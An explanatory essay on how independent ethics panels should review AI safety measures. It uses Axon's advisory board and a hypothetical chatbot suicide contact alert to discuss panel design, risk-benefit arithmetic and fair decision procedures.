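In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which is led by an Axon executive and advises on a limited number of products a year. A year later, The Markup found that Axon had apparently removed the old board's reports from its website and had published none from the new council. Axon told reporters that it was still exploring a Taser drone but had none for sale. By then it had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones for police and military use.

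Axon has also gone back to face recognition. In December 2025, the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced a limited trial with Axon of body cameras that use the technology. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Daily Herald, that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. Smith called the trial early-stage field research, not a product launch. The technology may well have improved since 2019, when the board made better accuracy a condition, so a trial isn't necessarily a mistake. But the board had also wanted evidence of a benefit first.

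Axon's drone business has meanwhile grown. CNA's *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio* reports that Axon said in November 2026 it would put another $1.2 billion into the company. The police programme Axon runs with Skydio's drones gives officers an early view of an incident, which is a very different use from firing a Taser at someone. Axon still says in its press releases that an independent council guides its product design.

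### Advice or veto

The Axon board had influence as long as the company was willing to listen, and lost it when the chief executive badly wanted something. The resignations probably did more than the vote to stop the drone, although Axon was also facing public criticism by then. But members could resign only once, and afterwards the company was free to choose a council that gave it less trouble.

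The obvious remedy is to give the panel a veto over unproven safety measures. Research ethics committees can already veto studies, but company advisory councils generally have no such power. The case for a veto is that a company most needs to hear "no" when it is in a hurry, which is also when it is most likely to ignore advice.

There are decent arguments against giving the panel a veto. Four members of Axon's board voted for the pilot or at least not against it, and they may have been right that the drone would save some people from being shot. A panel with a veto may refuse too often, because its members can be publicly blamed for approving a harmful measure, while the harm from blocking a useful one is hard to see. The company may also respond by appointing more lenient members or bringing fewer proposals to the panel.

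A reasonable compromise is to make the panel's refusal binding only when an unproven measure adds a new risk, and to treat its opinion as advice in other cases. The panel should have to say what evidence would change its mind, so that a refusal doesn't last forever by accident. The company could ask a second independent panel to review the case, but only if it also hands over the first panel's reasons.

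The panel's veto should also cover new uses of a measure, so each approval should apply to one written purpose. If Axon's board had been able to block only the pilot, Smith could still have made his announcement, because it concerned a different use of the drone. If a company gets permission to alert a chosen friend and later wants to alert employers, it has to ask the panel again.

### Size, pay and appointment

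Committees vary a great deal in size. The American minimum is five, while in Britain the Health Research Authority recommends 18 members and the Economic and Social Research Council at least seven, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. A little arithmetic helps here. If each member has a 30% chance of noticing a certain flaw, independently of the others, then the chance that all of them miss it is

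0.7ⁿ

for a panel of n people. That is about 17% for five members, 4% for nine and 0.2% for 18. Most of the gain comes early, and a large panel is slow to assemble and makes it easier for each member to assume that somebody else has read the appendix. The formula also exaggerates the benefit of size, because members aren't independent. Five psychiatrists with the same training will tend to miss the same things. Seven to nine people from different backgrounds seems about right for a case like the contact alert.

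Panel members may tire of the work if they are unpaid, and may come to depend on the money if they are paid too much. Axon gave each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, $15,000 in all, and paid travel costs. Some members accepted the meeting fee, some declined it, and some gave it to charity. The Axon AI Ethics Board considered the money appropriate because the work took a lot of time, and that seems right. The fee should be the same whatever the panel decides and too small for anyone to depend on. Company shares would be a bad way to pay members, since their value may rise with a successful launch. Members with lived experience should get the same fee as the psychiatrist.

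Conflicts of interest can also be non-financial. A researcher who invented a similar alert, a charity that gets a large grant from the company, and a parent who is suing the company all have a stake in the answer. They may have valuable things to tell the panel, and they can do so as witnesses rather than as members. Publicly criticising suicide alerts is not in itself a conflict of interest, and a panel that excludes every critic will hear only from supporters.

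Axon chose the first members of its board itself, after consulting some of them. Several civil rights advocates declined to join, partly over the confidentiality agreements. A coalition of civil rights groups wrote to the new board that the process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. The board suggested and approved later members. This gives a company less control, but the board worried that it might keep choosing people like its existing members. A company could instead let outside organisations, such as a professional society and a group of suicide attempt survivors, each fill a seat. Members should serve fixed terms, and the company should be able to dismiss them mid-term only for misconduct or repeated absence. The head of the team that proposes a measure should have no part in appointments.

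Axon's confidentiality agreements covered products in development. Members could speak freely about a product once it was public, but if Axon dropped it, the information stayed secret. The same rule for safety measures would hide the lessons from abandoned measures, which are the most useful ones. A company that abandons an alert because it frightened people should let its panel tell other companies why.

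A standing panel gets better with practice and can compare a new proposal with earlier ones, but its members may grow fond of the company, and they won't know every subject. Consultants chosen for one case bring the missing knowledge. Because the proposer may pick agreeable ones, the chair should choose them, from a list like the one Oxford is setting up. Axon's full board met only about twice a year, and a chatbot company's panel would need to meet far more often. The board formed a smaller group that discussed face recognition by phone between meetings, and it learned to ask for briefings in advance after Axon's presentations had filled most of its early meetings. It also found that advice given late in development was harder to follow because changing a design had become expensive.

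### A panel for the contact alert

The contact-alert company could use a panel of nine, none of them its employees:

| Member | A question to ask about the alert |
|---|---|
| Engineer from a university or another company | What happens to alerts when the classifier is updated? |
| Psychologist who has worked on a crisis line | What should the notice tell the contact to do? |
| Psychiatrist from a hospital emergency department | Which users could an alert put in more danger? |
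| Statistician | Could the trial detect an increase in suicide attempts? |
| Clinical ethicist, as chair | May a user cancel a notice in the middle of a crisis? |
| Privacy lawyer | What may the company store about the contact? |
| Person who has had suicidal thoughts and confided in a chatbot | Would I have kept talking if I had known about the alert? |
| Person who has been called to help a relative in a crisis | What would I have done with this notice at three in the morning? |
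| Lay member, such as a retired teacher | Does the sign-up screen explain what the user is agreeing to? |

An engineer who built the alert and one of the employees who would read flagged conversations at night should attend to answer questions, but not vote. The chair should also invite someone who works with victims of domestic abuse to at least one session, because a user may have named a controlling partner as her contact. The chair could easily forget to invite this person because the proposal is about suicide.

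At Axon's rates, nine members would cost $135,000 a year plus travel. A small start-up would struggle to pay that, but it could share a panel with other companies. For a company with millions of users, the cost is not a good reason to go without a panel.

If the company hires an independent review board, it can send the board this list and ask which kinds of knowledge its members lack. The board can then invite people who have that knowledge as consultants. Consultants can't vote under the federal rules, so the company should ask for their advice in writing, where the board can't easily overlook it.

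### Captured and unqualified panels

A captured panel is one that has come to serve the organisation it is supposed to check. A long run of approvals may be a sign of capture. If a tenth of proposals deserve refusal, the chance that 40 in a row deserve approval is about 1.5%, so a panel that has approved its last 40 cases is probably too lenient. The run could also be innocent, if proposers withdraw bad ideas after talking informally with the chair. The panel can show this by keeping a list of withdrawn and altered proposals.

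Other warning signs are that members learn about a launch from the news, the chair reports to the head of product, or critics leave shortly after a refusal and nobody explains why. Secrecy makes these signs harder to detect. A company may have good reasons to keep an unreleased feature confidential, but it has few to hide the names of its panel members, the rules they work under, or how often it has overruled them.

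An independent panel can still overlook important risks if its members lack the right expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute noticed that committees tend to reduce AI ethics to data protection, perhaps because the law gives them clear rules to apply. A panel has this problem if it spends an hour on where the company stores conversations and five minutes on what contacts will do when notified. It is also a bad sign if only the proposer can explain how the alert works. The chair can test the members' understanding before the discussion by asking each of them to write down one way the alert could hurt someone. If several can't think of any, the panel should hear from someone who knows the system or the harm better before it votes.

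## Weighing expected burdens against expected benefits

Once the panel has a dossier, it has to judge whether the measure is likely to do more good than harm. Medicine has several methods for this, and simple arithmetic also helps. With plausible but invented numbers for the contact alert, releasing it comes out slightly better than withholding it, and testing it first comes out much better.

### Whose burdens count

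*Risk-Benefit Assessment in Clinical Research*, a set of lecture slides by Wendler of the US National Institutes of Health, defines risks and benefits as the bad and good things that can happen to a study's participants, weighted by their likelihood. But the contact alert also affects people who aren't participants in the usual sense, so the broader approach in *The Ottawa Statement* suits a safety measure better. The statement gives ethical guidance for trials that randomise whole groups, such as villages or clinics, and under it reviewers must also consider effects on groups, health systems and society.

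| Group | What the alert may cost them | What they may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk whom the classifier flags | Lost privacy, a quarrel with the contact, in the worst case violence | Help in time |
| Users the classifier flags by mistake | An embarrassing explanation, less trust in the chatbot | Occasionally a welcome phone call |
| Users who lose help | They stop confiding because they fear an alert | Nothing, unless they turn to someone better |
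| Contacts | Fear, a sleepless night, guilt if they miss the notice | A chance to help someone they love |
| Employees who read flagged conversations | Distress, and blame for a wrong decision | Very little |

Users who stop confiding in the chatbot are the easiest to forget, because they never trigger an alert. The panel should ask for at least a rough estimate of how many there will be, since leaving them out amounts to assuming there will be none.

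The panel should count only what the measure changes. Wendler compares the research with what people would experience without it, and under US rules review boards disregard the risks of treatment that participants would receive anyway. If the classifier already reads every conversation to decide when to show a hotline number, the panel shouldn't count that loss of privacy as a burden of the alert, but it should count an employee reading the conversation. Likewise, the alert doesn't benefit a user who would have phoned her brother anyway after seeing the hotline number.

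Wendler also reports that most commentators don't count payments to participants as benefits, even though all risks count, including financial ones. The company's gains should also be left out. An alert may well protect the company from lawsuits and bad headlines, but that doesn't make up for frightening a user.

Some philosophers would add the AI system itself to the list. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own, and that companies should prepare for it. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, disagreed in an August 2025 essay. He saw no evidence that current systems are conscious and called work on their welfare premature and dangerous. Anthropic says in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025)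 that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, but as an easy precaution it lets two of them end a chat when a user persists with abuse. Claude isn't supposed to do this if the user may be about to hurt themselves or someone else. Putting the user first also seems right for the contact alert. It is hard to see how a notice to someone's brother could hurt the model, so the panel can leave the model out when it weighs burdens against benefits.

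### How clinical and research ethics weigh

A clinical ethics consultant weighs burdens against benefits for one person, by that person's own values. One user would accept a dozen false alarms if her brother came over on the one night it mattered, while another would find a single notice to his mother unforgivable. The consultant has no reason to average their preferences, and may not make one of them worse off to help the other. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* points out that an intervention in clinical care is inappropriate if it poses any net risk, meaning risk that the likely benefits to the patient don't outweigh. In research, a low net risk may be acceptable.

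Wendler says there is no algorithm for deciding whether an intervention's benefits to a person justify its risks. He suggests asking whether an informed clinician would recommend it. For the contact alert, the clinicians on the panel would have to imagine advising several different users, including the one with the unforgiving view of his mother. They will probably recommend the alert to some users and not to others, which is a good argument for letting people choose.

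*The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) describes and criticises two rival methods that research ethics uses to weigh risks against benefits. Charles Weijer and Paul Miller developed one of them, component analysis, which splits a study into its procedures and judges each separately. Procedures that may directly benefit participants count as therapeutic. They must satisfy clinical equipoise, meaning that experts honestly disagree about which option is better. They must also be consistent with competent care, and their risks must be reasonable given what participants may gain.

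Non-therapeutic procedures serve only to produce knowledge. Researchers must keep the risks of these procedures as low as good study design allows, and the knowledge must be worth those risks. If participants are vulnerable, the risks may only slightly exceed "minimal" risk, which many regulations define as the risks of daily life.

In a trial of the contact alert, the employee's review and the notice would be therapeutic, but a monthly questionnaire about suicidal thoughts would not. The benefits of one component can't justify the risks of another. So if the company also wants to keep every flagged conversation to train future models, it can't justify this by the lives the alert might save. The value of what can be learned from the stored conversations would have to justify the privacy risk.

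Equipoise seems to hold for the alert, since Whiteside and Lockman disagree about OpenAI's version. But equipoise isn't sufficient. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* explains that a doctor who runs a trial also owes each patient an individual judgement. A chatbot company would have to meet part of this duty with rules, such as never alerting a contact the user has described as violent.

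In *Assessing research risks systematically*, Wendler and Franklin Miller object that the distinction between therapeutic and non-therapeutic procedures is unclear. Their net-risk test applies the same steps to every procedure. The committee first reduces the risks, then asks whether the procedure's potential benefit to participants compensates for the remaining risks. If it doesn't, the excess is a net risk, which is acceptable only if it is low enough and the procedure's social value justifies it. Finally, the committee adds up the net risks of all the procedures to check that the total isn't excessive.

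Rid and Wendler (2011), in *A framework for risk-benefit evaluations in biomedical research*, expanded the test into seven steps because they thought committees were assessing studies unsystematically. The committee first checks that the study is worth doing and its methods are sound. A later step departs from component analysis by allowing the benefits of one procedure to justify the net risks of another. Component analysis is stricter and better for safety measures, because otherwise a company could justify almost any data collection by attaching it to a feature that might save lives.

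The net-risk test handles the contacts better than component analysis does. For the brother, a notice is mostly frightening, so calling it therapeutic is odd. *The Ottawa Statement* counts every part of the tested intervention as therapeutic, which makes component analysis usable but doesn't identify how he benefits. An earlier paper, *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research*, had questioned whether the distinction between therapeutic and nontherapeutic procedures works for measures aimed at groups. Under the net-risk test, any burden on him that isn't offset by a benefit to him must be low. It also matters that he agreed. OpenAI lets contacts withdraw at any time, and the hypothetical company should do the same.

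Weijer and Miller replied in *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007) that the test fails five requirements, including protecting participants and explaining how doctors may offer a trial to their own patients. The matter is still open. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* (September 2026) presents Weijer's approach alongside a third, by Miller and Brody, under which a trial can be ethical if it avoids excessive risks and participants understand that they have joined an experiment.

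A panel doesn't have to settle this dispute, because under either method it would list the procedures, cut avoidable burdens, and check that the burdens imposed only for research are small. Cutting burdens can make a study less informative, as Wendler notes. If the company excluded users who live with their contact, it would avoid some ugly scenes but learn nothing about the contacts who could reach the user fastest.

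### How much social value is enough?

Both methods require social value to justify net risks, but neither gives an amount. Rid and Wendler's test is whether a fully informed and impartial arbiter would endorse the study. Steel (2026), in *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, objects that a committee still has no way to know what the arbiter would decide. He proposes a literal ratio:

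expected net harm to participants ÷ expected net benefit to everyone else

A study passes if the result is 1 or less. A separate ceiling limits the risk that any one participant may take.

Steel's example is the proposal to infect healthy volunteers with the coronavirus to speed up vaccine development. Infecting 36 young people, at an estimated 0.0025% risk of death each, gives 0.0009 expected deaths. There were about 15 million excess deaths in the pandemic's first two years. The study's expected benefit would therefore have outweighed its expected deaths even if it had only a one-in-300-million chance of reducing that total by 2%.

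By this standard, almost any sound trial of a contact alert would pass, because a few thousand people would bear the burdens and many millions of chatbot users might benefit. Steel accepts that his ratio will seldom rule out good research on a widespread problem. If he is right, the panel should spend most of its time on the ceiling, and on people such as the user with a violent partner. The ratio also applies only to informed adults who have agreed to take part, so it doesn't help a company that wants to switch the alert on for everybody.

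Steel also argues that committees shouldn't reject a worthwhile study because a better one exists. Comparing projects is mainly a job for large funders, who can move their money to the better one. A company that pays for its own safety measures is in the funder's position, so its managers should ask whether the money would prevent more harm if they gave it to a crisis line.

### The scoring formula of Allen and colleagues

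Allen and colleagues give hospitals a formula for weighing an AI tool:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm × uncertainty

expected benefit = probability of benefit × size of benefit × uncertainty

They define uncertainty as 1 ÷ confidence, where confidence lies between 0 and 1. For harms, this is a reasonable precaution. If a harm of size 5 has a probability of 10% and the panel's confidence is 0.5, the risk is 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1. If confidence drops to 0.1, the risk rises to 5.

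The formula also makes a benefit look bigger when the evidence for it is worse. A benefit of size 10 with a probability of 20% scores 4 at a confidence of 0.5, and 20 at a confidence of 0.1. This would badly distort the contact-alert case, because the company can measure false alarms fairly well but doesn't know what contacts do with a notice. Allen and colleagues can hardly have intended this, since they want more caution when evidence is poor. If confidence is the same for benefits and risks, it cancels out and doesn't affect which is larger.

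It seems better to keep confidence out of the formula, list the measure's possible effects, and give each one a probability. If the formula instead multiplied benefits by confidence and still divided harms by it, a confidence of 0.5 on both sides would halve the benefits and double the harms. The benefits would then have to be four times as large as the harms to break even, and a panel using this formula would reject many useful measures.

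Their advice on severity is more useful. They would start with severity values a reasonable person would accept, with death as the worst outcome, and then have focus groups of patients and the public correct those values. For the alert, people who have been affected by a false alarm could say how bad it was.

### Break-even efficacy for the contact alert

Break-even efficacy is the smallest effect at which a measure's expected benefits equal its expected burdens. It lets a panel ask whether a measure is likely to work well enough without first knowing how well it works. Here are the assumptions for the contact alert:

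| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Users who have switched the alert on | 1,000,000 |
| Share of them at risk in a given week | 0.15% |
| Sensitivity (share of at-risk users the classifier flags) | 80% |
| False positives (share of other users it flags) | 1% |
| Burden of each alert, right or wrong | 1 unit |
| Benefit of each alert that works | 100 units |

The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), of the share of weekly users who have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The other values are invented for the example. Showing these signs isn't the same as being in danger, and people who switch on an alert probably differ from other users. OpenAI also warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably.

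Out of a million users, 1,500 are at risk, and the classifier flags 1,200 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which makes 9,985 false alerts. So only 1,200 of 11,185 alerts, or 10.7%, are correct. The share is this low because safe users far outnumber those at risk.

Even a correct alert may achieve nothing. If efficacy is the share of correct alerts that work, the burdens and benefits are equal when

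11,185 × 1 = 1,200 × efficacy × 100

which gives an efficacy of 9.3%. In general,

break-even efficacy = (burden per alert ÷ benefit per working alert) ÷ share of alerts that are right

The company can do little about how much a life is worth or how much an unwanted notice hurts. But it can do a lot about the share of alerts that are right:

| Version of the alert | Alerts that are right | Break-even efficacy |
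|---|---|---|
| As assumed above | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| False positives fall to 0.1% | 54.6% | 1.8% |
| Lower threshold: 90% sensitivity, 2% false positives | 6.3% | 15.8% |
| Only for people with a past crisis, 5% of them at risk | 80.8% | 1.2% |
| Employees check every flag first | 53.3% | 2.9% |

The last row assumes that employees dismiss 90% of the false flags and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones. It also adds a tenth of a unit of burden for each conversation they read, to account for the user's loss of privacy and the reader's distress. Reading 11,185 conversations a week at ten minutes each would take about 47 full-time employees. This is expensive, but the review makes the alert much easier to justify.

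The row with the lower threshold matters because companies come under pressure to move in that direction. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* attributes most failures to block harmful content to classifiers that underestimated its severity, and reports that the company is adjusting the thresholds. That is a natural response when a false positive only blocks a reply. With a contact alert, the same adjustment would catch 150 more people at risk but send 9,985 more false alerts. If the true efficacy were 20%, the weekly gain would fall from 12,815 units to 5,680.

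The panel should also ask what period a false positive rate covers, because a rate that looks low in a dossier, such as 1%, may be intolerable in use. If the classifier wrongly flagged a new random 1% of users every week, about 41% of users would get at least one false alert within a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as crime novelists and fans of sad songs, so fewer users would be affected but some of them would be very annoyed.

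### What it is worth to find out first

Nobody knows how often a correct alert works. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 60% chance that efficacy is 20%, a 30% chance that it is zero, and a 10% chance that it is minus 20%. In the last case, one in five correct alerts does as much harm as a working alert does good, perhaps because the contact reacts angrily.

| Efficacy | Chance | Weekly result if the company deploys | Weekly result if it knew the efficacy first |
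|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | +12,815 | +12,815 (deploys) |
| 0% | 30% | −11,185 | 0 (doesn't deploy) |
| −20% | 10% | −35,185 | 0 (doesn't deploy) |
| Expected value | | +815 | +7,689 |

Deploying without a test gains 815 units a week on average. If the company could learn the answer first, it would deploy only in the good case and gain 7,689. Decision theorists call the difference of 6,874 units the expected value of perfect information. It is more than eight times the gain from deploying straight away.

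The gain of 815 units also depends heavily on the estimated chance that the alert works. If that chance is 56% instead of 60%, and the chance that the alert does nothing is four percentage points higher, deploying loses 145 units a week. Two sensible panels' estimates could easily differ by that much.

A real trial can give the wrong result. Suppose the trial leads the company to approve a working alert 80% of the time, to approve a useless one 5% of the time, and never to approve a harmful one. Following its result is still worth about 5,170 units a week more than deploying the alert untested. While the trial runs, the company gives up at most 815 expected units a week, or about 21,000 over six months. It recovers that loss just over four weeks after the trial ends. This assumes the company can recruit enough users for the trial.

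The alert probably works and could help 240 people every week, so making them wait for a statistician could be fatal for some of them. This is a serious objection to waiting, but the sum already includes those people. It also includes the 10% chance that the alert would hurt 240 people a week, which is missing from the objection. In a randomised trial, half of the participants would get the alert in the meantime.

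Waiting isn't always better. With false positives at 0.1% and the same doubts about efficacy, deploying gains about 9,800 units a week, and the imperfect trial adds only about 630 a week. A company that held the alert back for six months would need nearly eight years to make up the loss, so it would do better to deploy while testing. The panel should therefore ask how quickly the engineers can improve the classifier before debating whether to wait.

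### What the sum hides

A measure can have a positive total even if it harms some people to help others. Suppose 2% of all alerts go to a contact who responds with violence or tighter control, and each of these does half as much harm as a working alert does good. At 20% efficacy, the weekly gain falls from 12,815 units to 1,630. The total is still positive, but the company would be endangering 224 people to help 240, and many people would refuse to do that even if they accepted the arithmetic. Allen and colleagues want harms and benefits to be fairly distributed among groups of patients, and they suggest deploying a tool selectively, where it would clearly help. The company could apply this to the alert by privately asking users every few months whether they are afraid of the person they named.

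Rights are harder to fit into a sum of burdens and benefits. Judging by the sum alone, the company has as much reason to notify a woman's brother without her agreement as with it. Compulsory alerts might even score better, since they would reach people at risk who never open the settings menu. Steel responds to a similar charge, that adding up harms and benefits is utilitarian, by saying that one can add them up to answer one question while keeping other rules that no total can override. The panel can do this by fixing the rules first. It might rule out alerts without an opt-in and messages to a contact the user has removed, and then do the arithmetic only for versions that comply. A strict rule can also lead to deaths, so a member who wants an exception should be free to argue for one, but should do so openly rather than by adjusting the units in the calculation.

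Another objection is that the sum compares things with no common measure. *Reevaluating the Ethical Issues in Porcine‐to‐Human Heart Xenotransplantation*, a paper about transplanting pig hearts into people, argues that risks and benefits can't be weighted on a common scale, and points out that different review boards reach opposite decisions about the same study. Although nobody knows how many embarrassing phone calls equal a life, the company will either send the alerts or not, and either choice implies some answer.

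The panel can also make the comparison without any units. At an efficacy of 20%, there are about 47 alerts for each one that works. Roughly 42 of them concern people who weren't at risk, and five concern people who were. Panel members can say whether they would accept that, and so can people who have received such a call. It helps that most people can picture 47 phone calls, because Steel doubts that anyone can intuitively tell a chance of one in ten thousand from one in ten trillion.

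The most common objection will be that the weights of 1 and 100 are made up. Bernabe and colleagues answer that explicit weights are useful because they reveal where people disagree. Suppose three members rate the burden of an alert at 1, 2 and 3 units, which gives break-even efficacies of 9.3%, 18.6% and 28%. If all three expect an efficacy of 20%, two will support the alert and one will oppose it. Because the weights are explicit, the members can see that they agree about efficacy and disagree only about burden, which they might otherwise have missed. They can then ask people who have received an alert how burdensome it was.

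Bernabe and colleagues propose that the sponsor, who knows the product best, do the initial risk analysis and that the committee then make its own evaluation. Committees lack the time to do everything, but this gives the sponsor a lot of influence, since whoever lists the burdens can leave some out. One of the four authors also worked for the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and held shares in it. The calculation for the contact alert omits a burden too, the help that some users lose. If 5,000 of the million users stop confiding in the chatbot each week and each loses one unit, break-even efficacy rises from 9.3% to 13.5%, and deploying the alert untested goes from a gain of 815 units to a loss of 4,185. Knowing the efficacy first would still be worth 4,689 units a week, compared with rejecting the alert.

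The panel should therefore redo the proposer's calculation with its own figures and add at least one burden the proposer left out. In this example, doubling the burden of an alert turns the gain of 815 into a loss of more than 10,000.

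## Reaching and recording a decision

Nine people who have read the same dossier and checked the same arithmetic can still disagree about whether to release the contact alert. The chair has to turn their opinions into one decision and record it so the company can act on it and outsiders can check it.

### The order of the meeting

The panel should agree on what it knows before debating what to do. The chair starts with the facts everyone accepts. For the alert, these include the classifier's agreement with clinicians and the lack of data on what contacts do after receiving a notice. Members then list the facts they dispute and the evidence that would settle each one. They list disputes about values separately. A short pilot can show how many contacts open the notice within an hour, but the panel has to judge for itself whether a user should be allowed to cancel a notice during a crisis.

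Next the panel compares the options: the hotline number alone, a message encouraging the user to write to her contact herself, the alert in a trial, and the alert for everyone. Otherwise members tend to discuss only the proposal.

Before the discussion, each member privately writes down their preferred option and the main reason for it. This keeps the retired teacher from simply agreeing with the psychiatrist who speaks first. It also brings out knowledge that only one person has. Psychologists have studied how groups share such knowledge by giving each member some information that the others lack, so that the group can find the best answer only by pooling it. In a 2012 review of 65 such studies, Li Lu and colleagues found that these groups were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information.

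The chair should read out the reasons before the preferences. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learn each other's preferences at the start pay less attention to the information that follows.

The panel needs to vote only if discussion doesn't produce agreement. The chair shouldn't prolong the discussion to get agreement, because tired people give in. But a vote among several options can choose one that most members like less than another. Suppose four members want a trial, two want to postpone the alert and three want to reject it. The trial has the most votes, although five of the nine don't want anyone to get the alert yet. If postponing is the second choice of everyone who favours a trial or rejection, it beats a trial by 5 to 4 and rejection by 6 to 3. The chair should therefore put the options to the vote in pairs. Members who lose should write their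 own dissent, since a summary by the majority will probably make it sound weaker.

### A committee that judged single requests

The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee (CompAC) is a good model for much of this. Compassionate use means giving a patient an unapproved drug outside a trial. In 2015 the drug company Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, expected many requests for daratumumab, a promising drug for a bone marrow cancer, and had little to spare. It asked medical ethicists at New York University to set up an independent committee. *A Pilot Experiment in Responding to Individual Patient Requests for Compassionate Use* (Caplan, Bateman-House and Waldstreicher, 2019) describes the committee's first 19 months.

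The committee began with ten members from five countries, including doctors, ethicists and patient advocates. It met online every week. Any member could join the discussion, but only three voted, one from each group. The voters changed weekly, and the organisers withheld their names until the day before so that nobody could lobby them. Janssen's staff and outside cancer specialists answered questions in an open session and left before the vote.

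Committee members saw each patient's age, medical history and whether anyone depended solely on the patient, but not the patient's gender, race or nationality, or the names of patients or doctors. They asked whether the drug was likely to cause unacceptable harm, whether there was evidence that it could help this patient, and whether the patient was fit enough to benefit for a reasonable time. Age and dependants counted only as tie-breakers when there wasn't enough of the drug, which rarely happened. The committee refused to consider jobs, income or marriage. Some members remembered the Seattle committee of the early 1960s that had used such facts to choose who got dialysis.

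| Stage | Requests |
|---|---|
| Received by Janssen | 331 |
| Withdrawn | 7 |
| Screened out by Janssen | 144 |
| Judged by the committee | 180 |
| Recommended by the committee | 163 |
| Approved by Janssen | 165 |

Janssen followed every recommendation to approve. It also approved two patients whom the committee had first turned down, after their doctors sent more information. Early on, members could vote only yes or no, and they twice voted no when they meant "not yet". The committee then added the option of asking for more information. A panel on safety measures also needs a way to do this, and postponing the decision provides one.

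Janssen screened out the weaker requests before the committee saw them, so the committee's approval rate of about 91% doesn't show that it was lenient. Janssen turned away 144 of the 159 requests that weren't approved through this process. Many of the 144 were for patients who had other treatments to try or could join a trial. But Janssen turned away 62 because the balance of benefit and risk was unfavourable or unknown, which is the kind of judgement an independent committee exists to make. A safety panel should therefore see a random sample of the proposals that the company's staff have screened out.

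Blinding transfers quite well to these decisions. The panel doesn't need to know which executive supports the alert or when a competitor will launch one. In a single user's case, the chair can remove the user's name and nationality but should keep facts that affect her safety, such as that she lives with the contact.

CompAC was less successful at hearing from patients and learning from results. The request form had a space for the patient's own words, but doctors mostly pasted in the medical history, and no patient's account reached the committee. Members repeatedly asked whether the people they had approved got better. Janssen could tell them only how many requests it received for further supplies, a rough sign of survival. Caplan and colleagues, who were involved in running the pilot, call it a success on the basis of its procedure, which they describe as fair, transparent and based on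 evidence. Johnson & Johnson also funds the committee's organisation and staff, according to NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee*.

### When the decision can't wait

A panel can decide quickly if it plans to. CompAC promised an answer within five business days and approved all six of its emergency requests within one business day. *Ethics review in compassionate use* reports that a working group of an ethics committee in Bologna usually decides on compassionate use within 72 hours.

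American drug rules provide a useful model for urgent cases. Under "expanded access", a patient with a serious or life-threatening disease may get an unapproved drug outside a trial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026) sets out the conditions. The patient must have no satisfactory alternative and be unable to get the drug through a trial, and the treatment must not interfere with the drug's development. The doctor must judge that the drug is probably no riskier for the patient than the disease. The FDA, which may know more about the drug, must separately find that the potential benefit justifies the risk. The manufacturer must also agree, because the FDA can't compel it to supply the drug.

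A doctor who files a new application normally waits up to 30 days and needs approval from an ethics board, although the board's chair can approve treatment for a single patient alone. If the patient needs treatment within hours or before the next business day, the doctor can phone the FDA and start as soon as it agrees. The doctor must normally still get informed consent and has several duties afterward.

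| Time | Expanded access for one patient | Equivalent for a safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | The FDA authorises treatment by phone | The panel's chair and an on-call clinician authorise the measure by phone |
| Within 5 working days | The doctor informs the ethics board | The chair informs the whole panel |
| Within 15 working days | The doctor or company files the full application | The proposer files the full proposal |
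| After treatment or use | The doctor or company reports the results, including harms | The company reports what happened to the user and the contact |
| Next similar case | The ethics board normally reviews it in advance | The panel decides in advance |

The federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires doctors to report results. Once they determine that a reaction is serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug, they must also report it within 15 calendar days, according to the FDA.

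Suppose the alert is in a trial, and a user in the group without it writes that she has taken an overdose and wants her sister to know. The chatbot should tell her to call an ambulance, but it can't contact her sister. An employee could phone the chair and the clinician, who could approve a message to the sister in this one case. One exception wouldn't ruin the trial, but fifty might, and needing that many would suggest that the trial's design was wrong.

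Under expanded access, an outside regulator can authorize emergency use of an unapproved drug by phone, whereas an AI company would be seeking approval from people it pays. The product team should therefore never have the authority to approve a safety measure. An emergency drug approval also covers only one patient, so an urgent approval for a safety measure should name the people it covers and expire on a fixed date.

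### What makes the procedure fair

People who lose the argument need a reason to accept the decision anyway. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on this problem in the late 1990s, when American health insurers were deciding which treatments to pay for. They thought that people with different values would never agree on one principle for setting limits, but could agree on a fair way of setting them. They called their approach "accountability for reasonableness". It has four conditions:

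| Condition | What it requires | For the contact alert |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The decision and its reasons are public | The company publishes a short version of the record |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant | Users' safety and privacy count, and good press for the company doesn't |
| Revision and appeal | People can challenge a decision, and new evidence can change it | A user, contact or employee can ask the panel to look again |
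| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that the other conditions hold | An outside body checks the records once a year |

CompAC met these conditions in part. The organisers published its criteria and numbers, but kept most members' names secret during the pilot. Patients could appeal only with new facts, such as a recent laboratory result, and 16 of the 20 resubmitted requests succeeded. A doctor who thought the committee had reasoned badly from the same facts could not appeal on that basis. Janssen had promised to be guided by the committee but was not bound by it.

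The relevance condition is the weakest, because Daniels and Sabin can't say exactly who counts as fair-minded. A father whose son has died may find the privacy argument against the alert offensive without being unreasonable. A panel can also follow all four conditions and still approve a harmful alert.

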